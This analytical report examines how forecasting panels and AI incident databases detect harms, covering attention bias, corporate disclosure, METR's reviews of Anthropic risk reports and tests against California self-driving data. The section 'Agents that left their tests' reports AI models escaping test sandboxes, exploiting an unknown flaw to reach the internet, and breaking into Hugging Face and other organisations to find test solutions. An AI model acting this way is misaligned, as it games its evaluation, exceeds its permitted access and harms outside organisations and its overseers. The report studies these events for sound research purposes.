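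LEAP's forecast of time horizons went out of date almost immediately. The median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's Mythos result of 3 hours 6 minutes appeared while the survey was still open. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth that experts expected over eight months had appeared within 18 days of the survey's launch. The public's median forecast of 3 hours was already too low. The question remained valid, but the published forecast was no longer much use for predicting the year-end horizon, with more than seven months still to go.

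In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by December, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she considered this much too conservative. But most of her range lay above 16 hours, beyond what METR's suite could reliably measure. Kinniment and colleagues present results from the November replacement in a post whose title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The replacement contains longer tasks, so anyone scoring Cotra's forecast must decide whether a horizon measured on different tasks counts.

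### Expired, too narrow or never asked

A fixed panel may miss an event because a question's deadline has passed, because its criteria are too narrow, or because nobody wrote a relevant question, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether such an attack, with a large language model playing an important part, would occur before January 2025. It attracted 132 forecasters, the forecast ended at 0.4%, and the question resolved as "no". That was presumably correct, but the series ends there, well before the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

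The final 0.4% also doesn't mean that forecasters thought the danger was fading. If an event has a constant chance *q* of happening each month, the chance that it happens within the remaining *m* months is

$$p = 1 - (1 - q)^m$$

If *q* were 1%, the forecast would start at 14% when the question opened, 15 months before its deadline, and fall to 1% with a month to go. An analyst can remove this effect by converting each forecast into a monthly rate, or the organisers can open a new question with the same wording and a later deadline.

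LEAP's release question was too narrow to include the June directive. A companion question about government restrictions on access to any AI system, released or not, would have captured it. The persuasion question is more like an expired question, except that the source needed to answer it disappeared before the deadline.

These are faults of maintenance and drafting, and a panel's organisers can fix many of them without waiting for the news. The case for opportunistic sources is much stronger when the panel never asked about a risk. Even then, people may have discussed the risk for years, and the organisers may have left it out because a panel has room for only a few questions.

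### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. About a week later, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, OpenAI announced that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had done it during a test. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in other software, used it to reach the internet, and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solution.

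OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three intrusions that the affected organisations had not noticed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests had left the connection open. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, models from Google and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests.

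The AI Digest survey had no question about whether an agent would actually get out of a test. The closest was about OpenAI's rating for "model autonomy", which covered the ability to adapt and to evade attempts at shutdown. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that the rating would rise from "low" to "medium", and it did so before April 2025. That result was a relevant warning, more than a year ahead, but it concerned only what a model could do. The risk questions that LEAP reported from its survey of May and June 2026, just before the disclosures, did not cover whether an agent would get out of a test either.

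OpenAI was running a fixed test when its models broke out. The test's score counted the tasks a model solved and was not designed to record a breakout. If nobody had noticed the break-in, a stolen solution could even have raised the score.

The first public sign therefore came from an opportunistic source, the victim's own statement. This supports the coverage argument, with two qualifications. First, ABC News notes that some people in the industry had long feared an autonomous AI cyberattack, so a panel could have asked about one. Second, for about a week the public evidence was consistent with a criminal using an AI agent. Someone recording the incident then could easily have filed it under misuse, although the underlying problem was a developer's failure to contain its own models.

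Anthropic's three cases are a harder test for opportunistic sources. No victim had complained, and there was apparently nothing for a journalist to report. The company found the cases because it had kept its records and searched all of them after a rival's disclosure. A smaller check would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

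### The autumn intrusions

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 was different because warnings came well before the reports of harm. By June, the cybersecurity tests that Epoch AI reviewed showed that leading models had strong hacking skills. That month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months.

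*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since that warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that attacks would probably grow because attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

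Fixed instruments had covered this risk through capability tests, which measured the relevant skills, and through LEAP, which asked about financial losses. The median LEAP expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly, up from almost $21 billion for 2025. But an annual count of complaints to a US agency can't reveal a rise in attacks on British organisations within weeks.

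The attacks were also less sophisticated than the exploit-writing that most of the tests measure. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, together with software designed for testing an organisation's defences. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools changed the speed, scale and cost of attacks without giving them any ability that a typical attacker lacked. Someone who tracked only the best models' scores would have been right to worry about cyberattacks but could have looked for the wrong kind.

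So tests and expert judgement gave the first warnings, and reports from affected organisations later showed that the rise had begun and how the attackers worked. Those reports are weak evidence of how large the rise was, because the NCSC's public description gives no rate and organisations may have looked harder for AI involvement after a summer of publicity. Such changes in scrutiny are one reason incident counts mislead.

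### Informal reports of disease

Public health has a longer record of which kinds of sources first report a threat. Heymann and Rodier of the WHO estimated in *Hot Spots in a Wired World* (2001) that about 65% of the world's first news of infectious disease events came from informal sources, including the press and the internet. The WHO has since said that more than 60% of initial outbreak reports come from such sources.

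These figures show that informal reports are often faster, but not that official surveillance would have missed 65% of outbreaks. Many of the outbreaks involve known diseases, such as cholera, which health ministries already count and might have reported a few days or weeks later. So only some of the advantage comes from finding outbreaks that official surveillance would miss. The figures also don't measure how many other rumours proved false.

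The AI cases only partly fit this pattern. Hugging Face's statement resembles an informal report of a disease that official surveillance didn't yet count. The autumn attacks are more like a seasonal illness that doctors had predicted, with early clinic reports revealing that it had started.

### False alarms and invisible harms

A source that accepts reports of any kind of event will also collect many that don't matter. Suppose 500 reports arrive in a week, of which five describe a real new danger. A screening process that catches 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the others would pass on four real dangers and about 25 false alarms, so only about one alert in seven would be real.

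Large numbers of unverified incidents create a similar problem. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That shows a serious need for investigation, but an analyst can't treat every case as a successful break-in. Anthropic's earlier review of 141,006 runs found three.

Open sources also depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it with AI. This is relatively easy when an agent leaves thousands of traces on a company's servers, and much harder when a harm is slow and spread across many people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 LEAP survey, 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. If that happens, there may never be a single incident for a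 journalist to report.

Political decline can be similarly gradual. LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, would class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are in that class now. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that there will be at least four. News reports would cover many of the events along the way, but repeated classification is needed to show whether they add up to a change of regime. Fixed questions can cover slow harms like these better than open sources can.

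### Asking broader questions

Panels can also reduce the risk of missing something by asking about a harm without specifying its cause. LEAP asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance by 2031. The causes they most often expected were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

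Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough probability of 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%, that such an event occurs by 2031. The Metaculus forecast for a similar period is 80%, on the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deaths threshold is twice as high as LEAP's, but the damage threshold is a hundred times lower, which may explain much of the difference. The forecasters also differ, and the Metaculus question specifies a malfunction. Even when a question is broad, the choice of what counts can change the forecast more than anything forecasters learn in a year.

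The boundary also determines which events count. Nothing in the published accounts of the July break-ins comes near 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the break-ins would not resolve LEAP's question. They could still lead panellists to raise their forecasts if they answered again, but a rise from 62% to 70%, say, would not show whether they were worried about escaping agents, power grids or weapons. Finding out would require their written reasons or separate questions about each cause.

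A longer list of risks is a compromise between one broad question and many narrow ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Such a list can cover most of the field under general headings, but it is less useful for detecting changes in the form a risk takes. A heading like "cyberattacks" would have stayed the same while attackers switched to cheap models and automated tools.

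LEAP's questions about global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, don't require a complete list of dangers. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The figure for all causes includes dangers that nobody has named, to the extent that experts allow for them, but it doesn't identify which dangers to prepare for.

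Asking many specific questions used to be expensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that a team of superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Organisers could therefore track hundreds of specific risks, including those too unlikely to include in a 44-minute survey, and add new ones under agreed rules in response to events. It is less clear how well AI forecasters handle conditional questions, such as LEAP's questions about what happens if progress is rapid.

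If forecasts were easy to produce, panels would be much less likely to leave out questions about risks people have already imagined. But the panels would still depend on open sources to find out what happened. If a panel had asked in June 2026 whether an AI agent would escape from a test and break into another company, nobody outside the companies involved could have resolved the question until Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed what they knew.

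## How attention and disclosure shape news and incident counts

Open sources depend on people noticing a harm and connecting it with AI, so they tend to record more harms when AI is a popular topic. Attention bias is the distortion in a count that occurs when the chance of an event being noticed and recorded varies with public interest. It can make a harm seem to become more or less common when only the amount of news coverage has changed.

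### From a harm to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database. In an invented example, a clinic in Porto uses an AI program to sort patients' messages by urgency. The program marks a man's message about chest pain as routine, so a doctor calls him two days later than she should, and by then he has had a heart attack.

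To be counted, an incident first has to be noticed, and the man may assume that two days is a normal wait. The staff then have to realise that the program was at fault, when they might naturally blame a busy week. Someone also has to record the case, and the record has to survive. If the program deletes its urgency ratings after a month, little evidence will remain.

The fourth filter is disclosure. The record has to reach someone who will report it, but the clinic may fear a lawsuit and the man may not want his medical history in a newspaper. If a local paper runs the story, someone still has to add it to a database, and contributors who read mostly English-language news may never see a short article in Portuguese. Finally, the report has to fit the database's scope. An article about delays at clinics that mentions the man in one sentence may not count as a distinct incident.

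Suppose the clinic case has a 60% chance of passing each of the six filters once it has passed the one before. Its chance of reaching the database is then 0.6⁶, or about 5%. A case in which an American chatbot advises a teenager to skip her insulin, in a conversation that spreads on social media, might have a 90% chance at each filter, and so a 53% chance of reaching the database. The chatbot case is one and a half times as likely as the clinic case to pass any single filter, but more than 11 times as likely to pass all six. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would contain about 11 chatbot cases for every clinic case.

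Small changes over time multiply in the same way. If growing interest in AI made the clinic case 20% more likely to pass each of the first five filters, its chance of reaching the database would rise 2.5-fold, even if the database kept the same definition and the clinic's program got no worse. The chatbot case already reaches the database 53% of the time, so its chance can't double. Attention therefore distorts trends most for harms that databases usually miss.

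Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly linked to AI, especially when the victims speak English and can make themselves heard. Harms to people in poor or remote places are among the least likely to appear.

### Three factors in every count

An incident count is the product of three quantities:

$$N = E \times r \times q$$

*N* is the number of recorded incidents. *E* is exposure, the amount of AI use that could have produced the harm. *r* is the harm rate, the number of harms per unit of use, and *q* is the recording probability, the chance that a harm ends up in the database. If people have a billion conversations with chatbots, one conversation in a million causes harm, and the database records 2% of harms, *N* is 20.

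The OECD's monitor recorded 92 media-reported incidents a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025, about 3.5 times as many. Many combinations of the three factors would produce that rise:

| | Exposure | Harm per use | Recording probability | Total harm | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more dangerous | ×2 | ×1.75 | ×1 | ×3.5 | ×3.5 |
| Attention grows | ×1.75 | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.75 | ×3.5 |
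| AI becomes safer to use | ×5 | ×0.5 | ×1.4 | ×2.5 | ×3.5 |

The count is equally consistent with all of these possibilities, though they would call for quite different responses. The monitor's change of classifier in November 2024 may also have contributed to the rise.

At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents was rising but that their share of all the AI-related events its system detects was stable. News about AI in general must therefore have grown about as fast as the incident count. This is evidence against the explanation that AI did more harm while coverage of AI stayed the same.

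Dividing by the volume of AI news doesn't separate exposure from attention, though, because that volume depends on both how much people use AI and how interesting they find it. Dividing could even hide a growing danger. If use and harm per use both doubled, there would be four times as many incidents. But if an investment boom also quadrupled the number of other AI stories, incidents' share of AI news would not change.

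### A harm that became rarer per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the factors separately for one harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when an American user seeks support. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to all chatbots, they estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

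OpenAI had also published figures on how often its models respond badly in these difficult conversations. From those figures, the researchers estimated that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, and 8% by the last three months of that year. By these estimates, the number of conversations with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Total harm rose even though the average conversation became safer, as in the last row of the table.

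The levels are very rough because the researchers took OpenAI's figures, which come from difficult conversations, and applied them to all conversations about suicide and self-harm, including those with other companies' chatbots. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they found a 59% probability that exposure rose without an increase in harm per conversation, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation increased. The remaining simulations were inconclusive.

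Entries in the OECD's monitor that matched this harm rose almost tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the estimated harm rose only 1.7-fold. The number of entries per harmful conversation therefore rose almost sixfold. The comparison is imperfect because most entries concerned physical self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, which are much rarer than bad responses. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

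The duplicates arise partly because the monitor groups articles only within a four-day window, so a death, a lawsuit six months later and a settlement the following year can become three entries. For a famous case, *q* can therefore exceed 1, in which case it is better read as the average number of entries per harm than as a probability.

### Signs of attention in the data

The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a post by three business students on the database's blog, attributes this to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. The dip matters because 2022 is a natural baseline, being the last year before ChatGPT became popular. If a database takes in 70 reports in a year when it would normally have received 100, and then 140 the next year, reports appear to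 double when the real rise is 40%.

Reports surged in 2023, after ChatGPT's release the previous November. Many concerned ChatGPT itself, and others concerned deepfakes and image generators. The surge is weaker evidence of attention bias than the dip, because far more people were also using these products. Time reported that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often mentioned in incident reports before 2023, but that reports about deepfake video have since outnumbered those about all three combined.

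The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. The intermittent themes are the strongest hint that news interest affects the counts, since AI use seldom rises and falls from month to month as news interest does. But some harms come in waves, such as political deepfakes around elections.

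A theme's share of incidents can also shrink while its count rises. If a theme had fallen from 20% of the monitor's incidents in 2022 to 10% in 2025, its monthly count would still have risen from about 18 to 32. Shares help show what the media consider important, but they can't show whether a particular harm is becoming more common.

The AI Incident Database also depends on a small number of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named people behind 84% of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. If one of the busiest contributors left, the incident count could fall even if incidents were happening just as often.

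*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the database, each with between 1 and 58 reports. The number of reports was meant to indicate how much interest an incident had attracted, but often a single prolific contributor supplies many of them. One such contributor said they stopped searching when new articles offered nothing new or interesting, or when they ran out of time. Report counts therefore depend partly on how much time one person had to search, which makes them a weaker measure of an incident's importance.

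Contributors' interests may affect which incidents appear. Seven of the 962 incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues suggest the focus on police technology may be due to the small team of editors who submitted many of these reports.

Almost all the reports are in English, so the database can't support comparisons between countries. Some contributors now use translation software and language models to search foreign news. If more do so, recorded incidents outside the English-speaking world will rise even if the harms there don't.

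### When familiar harms stop being news

Attention bias can hide a growing harm as well as exaggerate one. Suppose a new kind of fraud has 1,000 victims in its first year, 2,000 in its second and 4,000 in its third. If journalists lose interest and the chance that a case is recorded falls from 2% to 1% and then to 0.5%, the database will record 20 cases every year, and the harm will appear to be constant.

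Coverage of robot accidents may be an example. Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Reports about self-driving cars then kept increasing, while reports about robots fell sharply. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in journalists' interest towards harms that affect more people. The database alone can't rule out that robots became safer, but it would probably show a similar decline even if they hadn't.

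Very common harms also overwhelm a system that records individual events. Time cites an estimate that xAI's Grok chatbot was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. No editor could open an entry for each victim, and the AI Incident Database sometimes covers closely related events with one entry. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that surveys are a better source for harms common enough to show up in them, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

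Counting entries and counting harms can give very different results. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. When the researchers estimated how many harms each entry described, the yearly total went from two to at least 10,014, because two of the 2025 entries described widespread problems rather than individual cases. Neither increase is a sensible estimate of how fast the harm grew.

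### What companies tell investors

Companies often know about harms that journalists could not discover, but they need a reason to disclose them, and the law seldom provides one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. California's law on frontier AI covers only a handful of developers and extreme events, and it doesn't require public disclosure of incidents either.

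US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. This encourages them to disclose harms that could cost them money, but not harms that fall only on other people.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined the effect of this rule using 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the filings never mentioned the type of risk involved in the incident.

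The gaps closely follow the financial incentive. Companies mentioned the relevant risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk.

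The 67% figure is generous because a general warning about AI errors could count as disclosure. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The study covers only incidents already in public databases. It also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Attention also affects what companies disclose to investors. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Anyone using this share as a risk indicator would have seen a sixfold rise in two years. Allmendinger and colleagues find that companies began to mention many types of AI risk at around the same time after ChatGPT's release, which suggests a common cause rather than separate dangers. But companies did not mention 99% of social system harms in their filings before 2024 and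 96% afterwards, so more attention doesn't seem to produce disclosure where a company has little money at stake.

### Disclosures that depend on a search

The incidents a company can disclose also depend on how thoroughly it has searched for them. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test transcripts found the three intrusions it announced in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which that search had missed. Staff identified the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many, and found no other case as serious.

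Anthropic's public count rose from three to four between July and September because of an event that had happened in January. A chart by date of disclosure would show a new incident in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would have to be revised to add one in January. A company that had never searched its transcripts might have a count of zero, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise those that search most thoroughly.

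The larger search makes Anthropic's count unusually informative. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have caught similar ones, but weaker evidence that it would have caught kinds of incident Anthropic has not yet recognised.

### Evidence that only reviewers saw

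Some AI companies publish reports on the risks from their models. Anthropic released a redacted version of its August 2026 report and gave METR access to a fuller one. The public version contained much unflattering information. Among other topics, thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

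In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the fuller version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

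Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying only on published reports would have rated the monitoring too highly. Withheld material need not always make a company look worse, because companies also withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review under such terms, outsiders might never learn that the review existed. So published reviews could be more favourable, on average, than the full set of reviews that companies commission.

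METR's next review had wider access but more redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

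In METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in mid-July, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Redactions prevent readers from weighing much of the evidence for this conclusion and make successive reports hard to compare. If next year's report contains more alarming examples, the models may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have withheld less.

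### What the curators offer

The people who run incident databases don't present their totals as rates of harm. The OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of incidents worldwide, and offers its data as a starting point for gathering evidence. It also plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions, which would reduce its dependence on the news. Chen and colleagues warn that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the AI Incident Database. It is fair to blame many misleading trend claims on the people who make them rather than on the databases, though charts of monthly counts encourage such claims.

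Mengesha and colleagues defend the counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Even a database that counts some incidents twice probably misses many more. A lower bound can show that a harm occurs, and sometimes that it is common enough to deserve attention. It can't establish a trend, because it can rise while the true number falls.

A stronger defence is that individual entries help to explain how harms happen. Richards and colleagues accept that the database's statistics reflect what people report more than what occurs, but they find its stories valuable for studying what happens after a harm. In one case, AI-generated nude images of female students circulated at a New Jersey high school. The reports describe how parents organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, and police struggled to investigate because nobody had recovered the images. The case shows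 how difficult it can be to hold anyone responsible when both the maker and the user of an AI system are unknown, which is useful to know even if the case is unrepresentative.

News reports are less good at explaining technical causes. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed findings after an accident, but most of its entries rest on journalism alone. Richards and colleagues describe one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Because it was a transport accident, regulators had published their own investigations, and a researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

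## Checking and correcting incident counts

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a media-based count against a fuller record. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, and penalises those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) used these reports to test how much the AI Incident Database reveals on its own. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the database, so the team had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

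### Six phases of a harm

During an epidemic, governments often have to act on unreliable case counts, so they try to judge what stage the outbreak has reached rather than exactly how many people are ill. Abraham and colleagues apply the same idea to types of AI harm.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody noticed one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very rare relative to use |
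| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents continue at a steady, high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Controls work well, and incidents are infrequent and mild |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The appropriate response depends on the phase. A regulator might only watch for news of a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

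The method has four inputs: incidents from the database, a measure of exposure, a model of how long incidents take to reach the database, and Google search interest as a measure of public attention. Simple rules then assign each month to a phase. A month without incidents counts as "no evidenced occurrence", and a steep rise over three months as "rapid expansion". Otherwise, the phase depends mainly on how far the month is above or below the series average.

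### The test on self-driving cars

The database held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, with no more than four in any month and none in 57% of months. California received as many as 22 collision reports in a single month.

The two monthly counts, compared from January 2019 onward, had a correlation of only 0.12. Late reporting explains little of the weak correlation. Shifting one series by two months raised the correlation more than any other shift tried, but only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

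Abraham and colleagues then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The two gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches will occur by luck, so the researchers calculated Cohen's κ, which compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On this test, the database and California's record agreed on the phase about as often as expected by chance.

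The rules made some of this failure unavoidable. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incidents, so the rules assigned the phase "no evidenced occurrence". Those months could not match because that phase never appears in California's series. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight matches expected by chance. That gives a κ of about 0.15, which is still poor. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, and there are only 74.

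The two records also cover different events. The database includes crashes in other states, while California's record includes collisions that no newspaper would report. The comparison uses collision counts, so even California's phases partly reflect how much the cars were driven.

Incident counts based on media reports can be misleading. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But the number of autonomous vehicle incidents in the database rose slightly over the following six months, which the researchers attribute to a spike in media coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but someone relying on the database would not have known that Cruise's collisions had nearly stopped.

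### What expert readers recovered

The researchers also looked for lasting changes in the average number of incidents. Their program found five in California's record and three in the database, and only two of the dates matched. The changes missing from the database include those in December 2021 and August 2023.

Reading the reports worked better. Abraham and colleagues set aside crashes involving Teslas, which had human supervision, and looked for signs that companies were expanding or withdrawing. They identified three events: a Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016, a Cruise crash in San Francisco in June 2022 that signalled a second large fleet, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. The two Cruise events fall within about six months of the changes the program missed. The reports include company names, locations and who was driving, which are lost in a monthly count.

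This evidence is encouraging but weak because the expert readers were the researchers themselves, who knew the industry's history and had access to California's data. A proper test would use a separate panel that had seen only the database.

The readers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and that changes in the number of crashes therefore come mostly from changes in mileage. That may be reasonable for self-driving cars, but it means the method can't detect a car that becomes more dangerous per mile. The researchers accept that they identified changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk.

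### Deepfakes, where there is no fuller record

No regulator counts deepfakes or the people who make them. Abraham and colleagues used 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they counted the "stars" that users had given to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and halved each star's weight every two years. They then used a statistical model to predict each month's incidents from the weighted star count, Google searches for "deepfake", and a smooth trend over time. They measured risk as the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

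This measure jumped in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its baseline for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023, so the researchers argue that the correction revealed an earlier change. They link this change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But they write in their appendix that Roop set off a surge of interest in 2023, which is too late to explain a change in March 2022.

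The date also depends on the settings. In checks that gave old stars more or less weight, the main break fell between September 2021 and February 2022. When the program divided the period into five segments instead of three, the large jump came in January 2023, and risk was almost back to average by February 2025. The database was then recording 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any segment, yet the phase rules classed the harm as "rare and mitigated" because the number of stars had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfake tools had become less harmful or the number of stars had grown faster than the number of incidents.

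The paper also credits an August 2020 TikTok policy with a sharp fall in risk, based on comparing the three months before and after it. The database then recorded roughly one deepfake incident every three to five months, so a single incident could decide the result.

The most secure finding is that recorded deepfake incidents rose from about 0.3 a month just before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards. Any estimate of how much of that increase was a rise in harm depends on how well each correction works.

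### Dividing by exposure

To turn an incident count into a rate, an analyst divides it by the amount of use that could have produced those incidents. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues had California's mileage data from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in that period, and the database recorded 39 incidents, a rate of 1.67 per million miles.

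The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The researchers take this as a sign that the incidents resulted from more driving rather than greater danger. But a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the rate were constant (p = 0.274).

The incidents also came from several states, while the miles came only from California. If a company moved half its cars from California to Arizona and nothing else changed, the recorded mileage would fall and the incident rate would seem to rise. The mismatch is worse with deepfakes, because a star shows that someone liked a program, not whether or how often they used it.

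### Adjusting for reporting delay

Incident counts for the most recent months are usually too low because some reports have not arrived yet. If half of all incidents normally reach the database within a month, and it contains 10 from last month, the best estimate of that month's total is 20.

Correcting recent counts for reporting delays requires a stable pattern of delays. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter the database, but since 2021 half have arrived within a day and 97.7% within four months. Using the old delays would greatly inflate recent counts. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days, so the counts for the last six months had to be adjusted.

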